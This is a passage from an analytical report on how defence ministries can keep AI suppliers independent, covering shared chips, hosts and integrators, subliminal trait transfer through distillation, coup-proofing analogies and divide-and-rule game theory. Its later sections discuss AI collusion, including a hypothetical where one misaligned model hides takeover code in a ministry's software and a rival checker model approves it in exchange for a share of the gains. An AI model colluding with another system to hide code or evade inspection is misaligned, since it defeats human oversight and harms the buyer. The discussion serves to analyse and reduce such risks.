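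It is also useful to measure how closely the main model's errors match when it answers the same questions twice. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, errors in separate answers by the same model correlated at 0.91, compared with 0.59 for different models. If the correlation between the main model and the second model is almost as high as the main model's correlation with itself, the ministry is paying for a second supplier that provides little independent check on the first.

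The result applies only to the model versions tested. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) calls the vendor's name weak evidence of independence and recommends measuring the correlation again whenever a model changes. The ministry can reuse its tasks if it keeps them secret from the developers, and should add new ones as its work changes.

The 50 tasks that both models failed are worth reading one by one. If most of them involve, say, handwritten forms or one region's land law, the ministry can keep experienced people on that work whichever models it buys.

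## Tracing what the suppliers have in common

A ministry can test two models on thousands of its own documents without learning that both run in the same building. To find that out, it has to trace what each supplier depends on and look for anything they share.

Whatever the suppliers share limits what extra suppliers can achieve. Suppose each one has a 10% chance of disappearing in a given year for reasons of its own, and there is a further 2% chance that something they all depend on fails. If *p* is the first chance, *c* the second and *n* the number of suppliers, then:

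*Chance of losing every supplier = c + (1 − c)pⁿ*

| Suppliers | If the chance of a shared failure is 2% | If it is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.8% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 2.0% | 1.0% |

Adding a second supplier removes most of the danger, but there is almost no further benefit from adding a fourth. A ministry with two suppliers would gain about as much by halving the chance of a shared failure as by hiring two more suppliers.

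### Two rockets with one engine

The US government kept two rocket families in service, Atlas V and Delta IV, so that it could still reach orbit if one was grounded. United Launch Alliance built both, and both used versions of the same upper-stage engine, the RL10. On October 4, 2012, the RL10 on a Delta IV carrying a GPS satellite produced too little thrust. According to *Atlas V green light after RL-10 is exonerated* (Bergin, 2012), the upper stage ran its engine longer to compensate, and the satellite still reached the right orbit.

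ULA nevertheless postponed the next Atlas V launch, because the Atlas engine might have the same fault. Investigators traced the low thrust to a fuel leak inside the thrust chamber. On December 7, United Launch Alliance (2012) announced that it had dealt with "all credible crossover implications" for the Atlas. The Atlas flew four days later, after 68 days in which neither rocket had flown.

The Delta IV was delayed much longer. United Launch Alliance (2013) cleared its next flight for May 22, more than seven months after the leak. Aviation Week's *No Root Cause Found For RL10 Leak* reported that investigators had still not found the underlying cause. In October 2013 United Launch Alliance postponed another Delta IV launch because the continuing investigation had changed some of its conclusions, according to the company's *Delta IV to Launch GPS IIF-5 for the U.S. Air Force* (2013).

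The Atlas engine never failed in this episode, but doubt about a shared part was enough to stop both rockets. Because the two engines were different versions, ULA could clear one five months before the other. A ministry that finds a hidden fault in its main AI model will likewise have to ask whether the standby has it, and will get an answer sooner if it already knows what the two have in common.

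### From chips to contractors

The ministry should draw its map for one job at a time. For each model that could do the job, it lists what the model needs to answer a question and what went into making it. It then identifies who provides each item and whom those companies depend on.

Chips are at the bottom of the supply chain. Google designs its own, which can protect Gemini from a flaw in Nvidia's. However, both companies have their chips made by TSMC, whose most advanced factories are mostly in Taiwan. A blockade of the island would stop every developer from adding or replacing chips, but those already in data centres would still work, so buyers would notice the effects over months. This dependence is easy to overlook in a national programme. Gupta (2026) points out in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* that 90% of India's AI computing runs on American servers with chips made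 in Taiwan, although India's government presents its AI plans as a route to sovereignty.

A data centre can fail much faster. Gupta also writes that Iranian drones hit AWS data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates in 2026. A customer that ran two developers' models in one of those buildings could have lost access to both within hours.

Some of the Pentagon's suppliers also rent computing power from each other. Reflection AI, a start-up that publishes its models' weights, will pay SpaceX $150 million a month for it through 2029, according to *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026). If the Pentagon runs Reflection's model on its own networks, a fire at a SpaceX data center won't stop it. But Reflection may need that computing power to train its next model, and SpaceX sells a competing model, Grok.

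Models from different suppliers can also reach users through the same integrator. Claude and its replacements all reached Maven's users through Palantir's platform, so a fault there would cut those users off from every model at once. A fault in the software that connects programs to models can do the same. In March 2026 hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free tool that lets one program use many developers' models. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that programmers typically download the tool millions of times a day and that the code was designed to steal login credentials. A ministry that installs such a tool to make switching easier could lose access to all its suppliers if the tool is compromised.

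One victim of the LiteLLM attack was Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for customers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Stolen training secrets are mainly a problem for the developers. Secretly altered data is a greater risk to buyers, because if a contractor sold the same false examples to two developers, both models could end up with the same fault. There is no public sign that this happened at Mercor.

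Suppliers can also share an investor. *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Nvidia was in early talks in October 2026 to buy Reflection or increase its $800 million stake in the company. Nvidia might instead hire Reflection's staff and take its technology, which could avoid a lengthy review by regulators. Buying the company or hiring its staff would leave the Pentagon with one fewer supplier, even if the Pentagon cancelled no contracts.

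A fall in the stock market could hurt companies that have no investor in common. In the Chatham House paper *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, Bego (2026) describes growing doubt among investors about whether spending on frontier AI will pay off. If they all stopped funding developers in the same year, several developers might have to raise prices or drop unprofitable customers at the same time. Bego thinks a market correction could also shift attention to cheaper open-source models, so a buyer that already used one would suffer less.

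### When one model learns from another

Developers often train a new model on the answers of a stronger one, a practice called distillation. In April 2026 Elon Musk testified that xAI, now part of SpaceX, had to some extent distilled OpenAI's models, according to Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026). The Pentagon offers ChatGPT and xAI's Grok as alternatives, but Grok may have learned some of ChatGPT's mistakes.

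A developer can filter out mistakes it recognises, but Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that a model can also pass on traits through data that seems unrelated to them. They called this subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any answer containing something other than numbers, then train a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the owl.

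Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when teacher and student started from the same base model. In their explanation, two copies with the same starting weights respond to training in similar ways, so when the student learns to imitate the teacher's numbers, its weights move towards the teacher's in other respects too.

Later experiments found that traits can pass between different models, but much more weakly. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many small open models, the students, on numbers from teachers with a favourite animal, and compared them with students whose teachers had no such preference. When teacher and student were the same model, the student's preference exceeded that of every comparison student in 97% of runs, and the median increase in those runs was 35 percentage points. With different architectures, this happened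 in only 14% of runs, with a median increase of 2.5 points. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), the difference arises because part of a model's internal representation of a trait is specific to that model, so the teacher's numbers teach another model less about the trait.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports no effect in Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. In other models, the effect usually faded if the student's standing instructions differed between training and testing. It also disappeared when the researchers retrained all of the student's weights instead of using LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and takes less computing. They concluded that LoRA caused the effect.

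The other two teams found evidence against that conclusion. In one experiment by Feng and colleagues, a fully retrained student named the cat as its favourite animal only 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student with the smallest LoRA add-on. But giving students more distinct examples strengthened the effect, and full retraining needed orders of magnitude more of them to produce it. Tang and colleagues also produced the effect with full retraining. A company that distils a rival's model may use far more data than these experiments did, so it is only modestly reassuring when a trait fails to transfer in a small experiment.

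Ordinary text seems to carry traits between different models better than numbers do. In work that Feng and colleagues summarise, a teacher model with a preference for, say, the United Kingdom answered everyday requests, and a filter removed every answer that referred to the preferred subject. The preference still passed to student models from other families. Later investigators found faint traces of it in the remaining answers. People and AI judges could often identify these traces by reading the answers, so a better filter might have caught them.

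A ministry should be most suspicious of two models that share a base, for example when two integrators adapt the same open-weight model. Hidden transfer of traits seems weak between separately built models. Distillation can still copy visible habits and errors, because it trains one model to imitate another. These experiments mostly tested simple preferences, so they don't show whether something as complicated as a secret loyalty would pass from one developer's model to another's.

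### How many of the eight are independent

The War Department's May 2026 announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, described all eight of its new partners as "leading frontier artificial intelligence companies". Emil Michael more precisely distinguished three kinds of company in remarks to CNBC quoted by DefenseScoop: open-source developers, companies with proprietary models, and infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and AWS.

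Several of the infrastructure companies also train models, but not the best ones. In June, Microsoft AI (2026) described its MAI-Thinking-1 as competitive with Sonnet 4.6, a mid-range Anthropic model. Reflection had not released an open model when it signed. Its first, Beam, came out in October and trailed the top Chinese models on a test of command-line work, according to Marshall's (2026) *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*. On a broader index, Beam scored about 17.7 and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46.5, according to FutureSearch's *Will a Reflection AI open-weight model rank as the #1 open-weights model*.

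| Company | Main role | Its own models | Frontier developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Cloud host | Amazon Ergo, about six months behind | No |
| Google | Developer, host and chip designer | Gemini | Yes |
| Microsoft | Cloud host | MAI-Thinking-1, mid-range | No |
| Nvidia | Chip designer | Nemotron, open-weight and no better than Ergo | No |
| OpenAI | Developer | GPT models | Yes |
| Oracle | Cloud host | None of note | No |
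| Reflection | Open-weight developer | Beam, far behind | No |
| SpaceX | Developer and host | Grok | Yes |

The eight companies therefore include three developers of frontier models, and this count is generous to Grok. Whether the three are independent depends on what goes wrong:

| Event | Frontier models still available |
|---|---|
| One developer withdraws | Two |
| A flaw disables Nvidia's chips | Probably only Gemini, if the Pentagon's copy runs on Google's own chips |
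| Grok has inherited a hidden fault from OpenAI's models | Gemini |
| Palantir's platform fails | None for people who work in Maven |
| Congress prohibits a military use | None for that use |

The hosts are still useful because, if a fire destroys one company's data centre, a model can continue on another company's machines, provided that security officials have already cleared it there. A buyer should therefore count combinations of a model and a host. GPT on Microsoft's cloud and Gemini on Google's would make a better pair than GPT and Grok on the same cloud.

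### Lawsuits, laws and shared limits

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofit groups asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the groups accuse the companies of breaking California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with other people's computer systems. The lawsuit covers all three frontier developers among the Pentagon's eight suppliers, as well as Anthropic, an obvious replacement if those three had to stop.

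The suit may fail. If it succeeded, it would bind all five companies on the same day, so having contracts with all of them would not help the Pentagon. The Pentagon could probably keep the models it already had, since the suit is about new ones. But it would stop getting better models, and it might stop getting repairs too if the court treated a corrected version as new.

By passing a new law, Congress could change what the Pentagon may do with all eight companies' products at once. The Pentagon's agreements permit any "lawful operational use", and Nvidia promised not to restrict the department beyond what US law requires, according to Waters (2026), in *Pentagon Broadens AI Partnerships With Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, Oracle and Others*. Swenson notes that the Democrats who won control of Congress in November have stressed the need to regulate AI. Officers who rely on AI therefore need a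 plan in case a use becomes illegal.

The developers might also agree to restrain themselves. Some of their chief executives support slowing down, and in November OpenAI's leaders proposed that companies agree on limits to how capable their models may become. Such a limit could help a buyer. If every developer stopped at the same level, the second-best model would catch up with the best, and each supplier would have less leverage. An agreement about permitted uses would give suppliers more leverage, since a buyer could no longer avoid the restrictions by switching.

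### One government behind every supplier

The Pentagon's announcement praised the "resilient American technology stack". For an American department, suppliers under American law are mostly an advantage. But a foreign ministry of defence that buys from OpenAI, Google and SpaceX depends on the American government for all three. If there is a 2% chance each year that Washington will cut off its access, the ministry's annual chance of losing all its suppliers can't fall below 2%, however many American companies it buys from.

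Gupta gives a recent example from the satellite industry. During the Iran war, the White House asked the American company Planet Labs to stop releasing images of the region, and the company then released them only case by case. The US government can also use the CLOUD Act to make American companies hand over data they store anywhere in the world, including in a data centre in a ministry's own capital.

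Gupta warns that a government could also interfere less openly, by having a provider slow its service or supply an older model, and that the provider could plausibly deny it. The warning does not rest on a documented case. A ministry could watch for such interference by running the same secret test questions every week and recording the speed and quality of the answers.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is evidence on both sides of the question. Gupta reads it as showing how much pressure a state can put on its own companies. But Anthropic refused the government's terms and won one of its two cases, so American companies don't always do what their government tells them. A foreign customer would have no part in such a dispute, and would have to hope that its supplier was willing to go to court, could afford to, and won before the customer needed the system.

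### What separation costs

In the earlier calculation, a standby that stayed available in half of the events that removed the main supplier saved an average of $80 million a year. If moving it to a separate host raised that share to three-quarters, the saving would rise to $120 million. The move is worth making if it costs less than $40 million a year, including security approval for the second host, a copy of the data and staff who can run both hosts.

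Mapping dependencies is cheaper. Bego recommends that companies run "tech decoupling" stress tests, in which they trace their dependencies and work out what would happen if they suddenly lost access to a market or a supplier. Ministries could do the same. Gupta wants states to disclose the hardware, models and data behind their military AI, and to update the disclosure whenever these change. A published map would also help an enemy choose what to bomb, so a ministry might show the full version only to auditors and a parliamentary committee.

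A supplier in another jurisdiction costs more. Bego finds that governments are seeking alternatives to foreign AI even where these are more expensive or less mature, and warns that countries may end up with systems that can't work together. China is the main alternative to the United States for frontier AI, but Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with the state's security services. Buying from both would make a country less likely to lose all its AI at once, but would also increase the risk of a foreign government reading its data.

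Building a national model is the most expensive remedy, and it may still leave a country dependent on foreign suppliers for the lower layers. South Korea has committed $75 billion to sovereign AI, but its national model project runs on Nvidia chips, as Gupta points out. Many countries could get much of the protection for far less money by keeping an open-weight model as a fallback, since it would still run after a merger or a lawsuit in California. They would still need foreign chips eventually, but the ones they had already installed would keep working while they looked for more.

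## What splitting armed forces has achieved

Rulers worried about depending on a single army long before anyone bought AI. A ruler who relies on one army can't easily refuse its demands, because the army can remove him and nobody else can stop it. Many rulers have therefore set up a second armed force outside the army's command, which political scientists call counterbalancing. It is one form of coup-proofing, which is anything a regime does to prevent a military coup. The evidence suggests that a second force makes coups more likely to fail but does not stop soldiers from attempting them.

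### Forces that watch each other

In *Coup-Proofing*, Quinlivan (1999) describes a successful coup as a rapid seizure of power by a small group, which the rest of the government then quickly accepts. A second force therefore has to be large, loyal and close enough to fight rebel troops near the capital before the coup succeeds, but it doesn't have to be able to win a civil war. It also needs weapons like the regular army's, so that plotters take it seriously, and a line to the ruler that bypasses the defence ministry.

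Saudi Arabia's National Guard fits this description. It recruits from the tribes that stayed loyal to the kingdom's founder, Ibn Saud, during a revolt in 1929, while the army recruits heavily from a region he conquered. In the 1970s the government moved the army to new bases near the borders and put the guard's main garrisons between the army and the capital. By 1998 the guard had eight brigades and the army nine.

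Rulers also divide their secret services. Nazim Kzar, Iraq's only security chief, nearly overthrew the government in 1973, and the regime then created several agencies with overlapping duties. Quinlivan compares this to a market with several sellers of security and one demanding buyer.

The second force can become a threat. Hafez al-Asad, who took power in Syria in 1970, created the Defense Companies to protect himself from the army and put his brother Rifaat in command. When Asad fell ill in 1983, he began to suspect that Rifaat wanted to replace him. Rifaat's four brigades were the largest force in Damascus. In February 1984 two other elite forces, the Special Forces and the Republican Guard, took up positions in the city. The stand-off lasted more than a month, until Rifaat accepted his brother's authority at a private meeting. Without those two forces, Asad would have had to rely on the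 regular army against Rifaat, even though he had created the Defense Companies to restrain that army.

### Coups fail more often, but soldiers still attempt them

Quinlivan counts 15 successful coups in Syria between 1949 and 1970, and Asad was still in power in 1999. This suggests that splitting the armed forces may have helped prevent coups, but Quinlivan studied three regimes because they had survived. Coups were also becoming less common in the larger Arab states for other reasons, such as the officers' loss of prestige after military defeats.

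Erica De Bruin, a political scientist, tried to correct for this by studying failures as well as successes. *Mapping coercive institutions* (De Bruin, 2021) presents data on 375 security forces in 110 countries from 1960 to 2010. The data include each force's equipment, deployment and chain of command, which helped her identify the forces that could realistically oppose the army.

De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d’état*, found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who had set up forces to rival the army. But these rulers did not face fewer attempts, and creating a new force raised the odds of an attempt in the following year. De Bruin (2021), in *6+1 Questions*, explains that a rival force can make the army resentful.

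A ruler can therefore be in more danger at first and in less danger later. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État* puts the success rate of coup attempts at nearly half. Suppose that a second force reduces it from 50% to 30%, but that the chance of an attempt doubles for one year:

| Situation | Chance of an attempt that year | Chance that it succeeds | Chance that the ruler falls |
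|---|---|---|---|
| One army | 6% | 50% | 3.0% |
| First year with a second force | 12% | 30% | 3.6% |
| Later years | 6% | 30% | 1.8% |

On these invented figures, the ruler faces an extra 0.6 percentage points of danger in the first year, and lower danger in the second year offsets this within six months. If the army struck before the new force was ready to fight, the danger in the first year would be higher, at 6%.

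The new force may not have caused all of the rise in coup attempts. Rulers are more likely to create one when they already fear a coup, so some of the attempts might have happened anyway. The studies of dual-sourced missiles have the same selection problem.

De Bruin also carried out 16 case studies to find out how counterbalancing works. Her evidence favours the theory that some soldiers have reasons to resist the coup over the theory that plotters struggle to coordinate several forces. Members of a separate force often depend on the ruler for their pay and status. After Rifaat backed down, for instance, Asad turned the core of the Defense Companies into an ordinary army division and cut its soldiers' pay to match. But armed resistance can also turn a coup attempt into a civil war, which De Bruin found more likely in countries with several security forces.

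Other researchers are less optimistic about coup-proofing. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, concludes that coup-proofing gives rulers more time but leaves the general risk of a coup high. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) found that the best precaution depends on whether senior or junior officers are plotting. A second force seems to improve a ruler's chances once a coup has begun, but its effect on his long-term safety is uncertain.

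### The cost in fighting ability

Just before the 1973 war with Israel, Egypt and Syria each received several hundred new T-62 tanks from the Soviet Union. Egypt gave them to the brigades that led its attack across the Suez Canal, while Syria gave them to the Republican Guard and two divisions in reserve. Syria's assault divisions fought with older tanks. Quinlivan reports that the guard seems to have lost much of its T-62 force on the third day, when two of its battalions attacked on their own.

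The guards' individual units are often good because they get the best weapons and the longest training. The damage comes mainly from poor coordination between forces that report to different people. Iraq's chief of staff during the 1990 invasion of Kuwait later said the Republican Guard had carried it out without his knowledge. Powell (2017) adds that a ruler who fears a coup may be unwilling to send the force that protects him away from the capital, and expects this reluctance to make civil conflict more likely.

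Iraq's rulers relaxed these precautions when they feared losing the war with Iran. In 1987 they decided to expand the Republican Guard and began recruiting for skill, bringing in competent officers and college students from many communities. The guard became the army's main attacking force, but it was no longer a small group from Saddam Hussein's home town. After the Gulf War he created a Special Republican Guard to protect him from other forces, including the ordinary guard.

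Caitlin Talmadge's book *The Dictator's Army* is the best-known study of this drawback. De Bruin writes that Talmadge and other scholars have demonstrated that coup-proofing can make armies less effective in battle and give security forces incentives to repress civilians. A ministry would repeat Syria's mistake if it held back its best AI model to monitor the others and gave the urgent work to a worse one.

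### How a ruler stops others from combining

Having two forces helps a ruler only if they don't join against him. *Divide and Conquer* (Posner, Spier and Vermeule, 2010) uses game theory to analyse how someone who would lose from other people's cooperation can prevent it. One of its games is the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or each catch a hare alone. Both prefer the stag, but a hunter who waits for it alone gets nothing.

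Two suppliers that want better terms from a ministry can be in the same position. Suppose that each earns $20 million by accepting the ministry's terms. If both refuse, the ministry has to give in and each earns $30 million, but a supplier that refuses alone loses the contract and earns nothing. The ministry can offer the first supplier an $11 million bonus for accepting, which brings its earnings to $31 million, more than it could earn by refusing. The second supplier knows this, so it accepts without a bonus, and the ministry spends $11 million instead of the extra $20 million that giving in would have cost.

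The bonus works only because the suppliers can't make a binding agreement. If they could, the second supplier could promise the first supplier $5 million to refuse. The first would then earn $35 million and the second $25 million, and both would be better off than if they accepted. To break such an agreement, the ministry would have to offer bonuses totalling at least $20 million, as much as it would lose by giving in.

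Posner and colleagues also study a repeated prisoners' dilemma, where each party would gain by betraying the other now but lose the benefits of later cooperation. An outsider can break up this cooperation with a bribe, a penalty or interference with their communication. Competition law does some of this for a government buyer. Suppliers that fix prices can't ask a court to enforce their agreement, and they risk being taken to court if they discuss it openly.

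Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier (2004), in *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule*, explain how a ruler who exploits everyone can stay in power. In their model, two groups could remove him if they acted together. If one group acts against him first, he raises its taxes and offers the money to the other, which then stays out. Each group expects this, so neither acts, and the ruler never has to pay the bribe. He still needs enough money to make the offer credible, and income from minerals or foreign aid helps. The tactic fails if the groups can commit in advance to refuse his offer and share the gains from removing him.

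Rival forces can cooperate for long enough to remove a ruler, as they did in Sudan. President Omar al-Bashir built up a militia called the Rapid Support Forces, partly as a counterweight to the army. In 2019, after months of protests, the two forces removed him together. They carried out another coup together in 2021, then went to war with each other in April 2023.

Victims may also fail to combine because they don't realise they face the same threat. *First They Came for the Others* (Che, Huang and Lim, 2026) models an attacker who moves against one victim while a second decides whether to help. Suppose a victim loses 100 if defeated and 20 if she fights, whatever the outcome, and that two victims who fight together are still defeated 40% of the time. A bystander who joins the fight then loses 60 on average. If she stays out, she loses 100 if she is next and nothing otherwise, so she helps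 only if she thinks the chance of being next is at least 60%.

In this model, an attack can be easier to get away with when the attacker loses more by making it. Suppose that his possible gains from the two victims are random numbers between 0 and 100, and that everyone knows which victim he values more. If he loses 10 by attacking that victim, there is an 82% chance that the bystander is worth attacking too, so the bystander would help. If he loses 50, the chance is only 33%, because accepting such a large loss suggests a special reason for choosing that victim, and the bystander would stay out.

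Other AI developers had to make a similar judgement when the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The punishment was so unusual for an American company that they could plausibly see it as a quarrel with Anthropic alone. But the model is not enough to show that they did, because OpenAI also had an ordinary commercial reason to take its rival's customer. Che and colleagues find that a mutual defence treaty can help victims unite by giving them more to lose if they stay out. A similar pact among developers would make it harder for a government to deal with them one at a time.

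### What carries over to AI suppliers

A parallel army deters a coup because it can fight the regular army, whereas a second AI supplier limits the first supplier's leverage because it can do the same work. Saudi Arabia's National Guard would be useful against a coup even if it could not defend the borders, but a second model that can't do the first one's job doesn't protect a ministry against losing the first. De Bruin's results therefore provide little evidence on whether having two suppliers will reduce prices or keep a service running. They are more relevant to Forethought's proposal for several providers of military AI, because loyal weapons might have to fight disloyal ones.

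Even there, the comparison depends on why the loyal side would resist. Human guards may have relatives in the regime, privileges to lose or crimes to answer for. Quinlivan cites a report that when Kurdish rebels captured an Iraqi prison, none of the 300 secret policemen and guards there survived. Men in that position can't simply change sides. AI systems may have no such attachments or fears, so their designers would have to instruct them to resist, and people would have to test whether they obeyed. They might also not resent a rival's better equipment, which could be an advantage. But copies of one model will probably all respond to a plot in much the same way, so it would be risky to expect some of them to refuse to take part, as a ruler can hope some soldiers in a disloyal army will.

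Companies compare more closely with rival armies in how they may react to a new competitor. A supplier that learns of a planned second source may raise its prices or stop cooperating while the buyer still has no alternative. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) draws on evidence that a dictator's success in splitting his forces depends on timing. A ministry can protect itself more simply than a dictator can, by getting the first supplier to sign a handover clause before announcing the second. The worst most suppliers can do is withdraw a service, which is also much milder than a coup.

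The theory of divide and rule applies more directly, because it depends on incentives and agreements rather than weapons. Competition law makes it difficult for companies to maintain agreements against a buyer, though it does not stop each of them from independently adopting similar terms. AI systems may also be able to make and keep agreements with each other, and a government can't assume that a law against price-fixing would prevent this.

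### When the ruler gains and the public does not

Posner and colleagues find that divide-and-conquer tactics can make society better or worse off, depending on what the divided parties would have done together. A government can save taxpayers money by dividing its suppliers to get lower prices, but a dictator who divides his army to stay in power may be protecting himself from people who would govern better.

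Lawsuits are a good example of both effects. *Exploiting Plaintiffs through Settlement* (Spier and Che, 2008) shows that one defendant facing many plaintiffs can settle their claims for less than the claims are jointly worth by making the plaintiffs separate offers. This reduces spending on litigation, but it also weakens the defendant's incentive to avoid harming people.

Dividing subjects may not even benefit the ruler. In a model by Brenton Kenkel, described on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, a conqueror collects tribute from several groups. If the groups fight each other, they have less energy to resist him, but the fighting also destroys wealth he could have taxed.

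The public benefits if a government can play AI developers off against each other when they jointly demand an excessive price, but not if it can find one willing to carry out an illegal order to spy on citizens.

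## Whether rival AI systems would combine against their buyer

Having several suppliers does not help a buyer if they all refuse the same work or demand the same terms. The companies might take a common stand, or the AI systems might one day cooperate in secret. In 2026 employees of Google and OpenAI tried to unite their employers against the Pentagon's terms and failed. But AI systems may be able to make agreements that companies can't.

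### Why the companies did not stand together

In late February 2026, as Anthropic's deadline for accepting the Pentagon's terms approached, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". According to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*, they asked both companies' leaders to refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Anthropic was defending the same two limits. The signatories thought the Pentagon was making each company afraid that the other would give in. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote, as quoted in *Employees at Google and OpenAI support Anthropic’s Pentagon stand in open letter*.

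Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) counted about 200 signatures on the evening of February 26, four-fifths of them from Google. By March 10 there were nearly 900, according to Fortune (2026). That is roughly one in 200 of the two companies' employees, but the share was probably higher among those who build AI models, since most of Google's staff do not. More than 100 of Google's AI staff made similar demands in a letter to its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, according to The Decoder. A coalition that included workers at Amazon and Microsoft urged those companies to refuse too, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026).

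The companies accepted the Pentagon's terms anyway. Fortune (2026) reported on the day of the deadline that OpenAI and xAI had already signed contracts allowing all lawful uses, and that xAI had also agreed to some classified work. Google had dropped its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance a year earlier. OpenAI was negotiating a deal for classified work while Sam Altman publicly supported Anthropic's limits, according to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya's summary of a report in The Atlantic. At least one senior OpenAI employee, hardware and robotics head Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned over the deal.

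OpenAI's leaders knew exactly where Anthropic stood, although the signatories blamed a lack of information. The companies had no binding agreement, which competition law would have made risky. Judging by the models of divide and rule, without such an agreement each company has a reason to give in first. OpenAI may have hoped to protect the same limits in another way. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted researchers with security clearances to track how the military used the company's models, and wanted to keep the models in the cloud and out of weapons.

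A joint refusal can also fail because one company never joins it. In the earlier example, the ministry's system was worth $2 billion over 200 days and the prohibited use was worth $1 billion. Even if every good supplier prohibits that use, the ministry gains by switching to a worse system that allows it and is ready at once, as long as that system is more than half as good. A joint refusal therefore has to include every tolerable supplier, and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms before the letter appeared. A buyer that fears a joint refusal may get more protection from a mediocre supplier with different owners and staff than from a second excellent supplier whose employees think like those at the first.

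### Yudkowsky's case that AI systems would cooperate

AI systems might be better than companies at making agreements that last. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, makes this argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He expects that 20 superintelligences (AI systems far more capable than any human) with different goals would cooperate with each other but not with humanity. A superintelligence might be able to tell which promises another would keep by reasoning about its code, which people can't do reliably.

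Suppose one misaligned model writes the ministry's software and a misaligned model from another developer checks it. The writer hides code that would let the two systems take over the ministry's computers. If the checker reports the code, staff remove it and neither system gets control, but if the checker approves it, the two can divide whatever they gain. A human accomplice would worry about being cheated afterwards, but a checker that could analyse the writer's own code might be able to confirm that the writer would share.

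The two systems don't need similar aims to combine against the buyer, because each may prefer half of the gains to none. The checker refuses if the two want exactly opposite things, or if it does well enough by working honestly. Suppose the plot has a 30% chance of success and would give the checker half of everything it could want. Joining is then worth 15% of the maximum, so the checker joins unless honest work gives it more than that. If human inspections reduce the chance of success to 4%, honest work only has to give it more than 2% for it to refuse. So even on Yudkowsky's assumptions, the buyer's inspections affect whether the systems have a reason to combine, though he doubts that people could inspect a superintelligence's work well enough to matter.

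*A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* reaches the same conclusion as Yudkowsky, but argues that the systems would not have to read each other's code. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) uses the example of cats, which have done remarkably well at getting people to feed them and pay for their medical care, yet have no influence when people and vets cooperate to neuter them. A weaker party can benefit from living with stronger ones and still have no say in what the stronger ones agree among themselves.

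### Drexler's reply

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks people have given up on rival AI systems too soon. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* he repeats the argument from his report *Reframing Superintelligence* that buyers and designers can readily prevent collusion among question-answering systems, even superintelligent ones. Collusion becomes harder as the number of systems grows and as their knowledge, goals and tasks differ more. A plot that depends on secrecy fails if one system reports it.

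Suppose ten checkers each have an independent 20% chance of reporting a plot. The chance that at least one does is 89%. If the ten are copies of one model and all make the same choice, the chance is only 20%. Designers can also limit what the systems know about each other. They can pass a checker only the finished work, give it no memory of earlier tasks, and have it judge each piece once, so that it has no chance to build up trust with the system it checks. Drexler claims only that some arrangements of AI systems would be safe, so an example of two systems colluding does not refute him.

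Yudkowsky would reject the assumption that the ten checkers decide independently. If each one understands its situation and would gain from the plot, they all have the same reason to stay silent, and adding more of them changes little. He and Drexler therefore disagree about what kind of system can do the work. Drexler thinks an AI can be superhuman at a bounded task, such as finding faults in a design, without having lasting aims or thinking about what other systems might offer it. Yudkowsky expects systems that capable to be general agents that do both. He accepts that weaker systems might fail to cooperate, but asks how they would protect anyone from the stronger ones that developers would build soon afterwards. Drexler answers that they could help people plan and build defences before then.

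Nobody can test either view on superintelligences yet. But a ministry that simply buys from two developers does not meet Drexler's conditions. Two general-purpose agents that share a network, exchange messages freely and work together for months are close to the case where he expects collusion to be easiest. For his argument to apply, the ministry would need more than two systems, a narrow job for each, and strict limits on what they can send each other. Rival systems can also harm a buyer without colluding, for instance if two agents misread each other's actions and start undoing each other's work.

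### Experiments with AI models that set prices

The closest evidence on current models comes from an economics paper, *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), in which two copies of GPT-4 set prices for rival companies over 300 rounds. Each model saw both companies' past prices and its own sales, and kept notes from one round to the next. The researchers told each model to maximise long-run profit but did not mention cooperation, and the models could not send each other messages.

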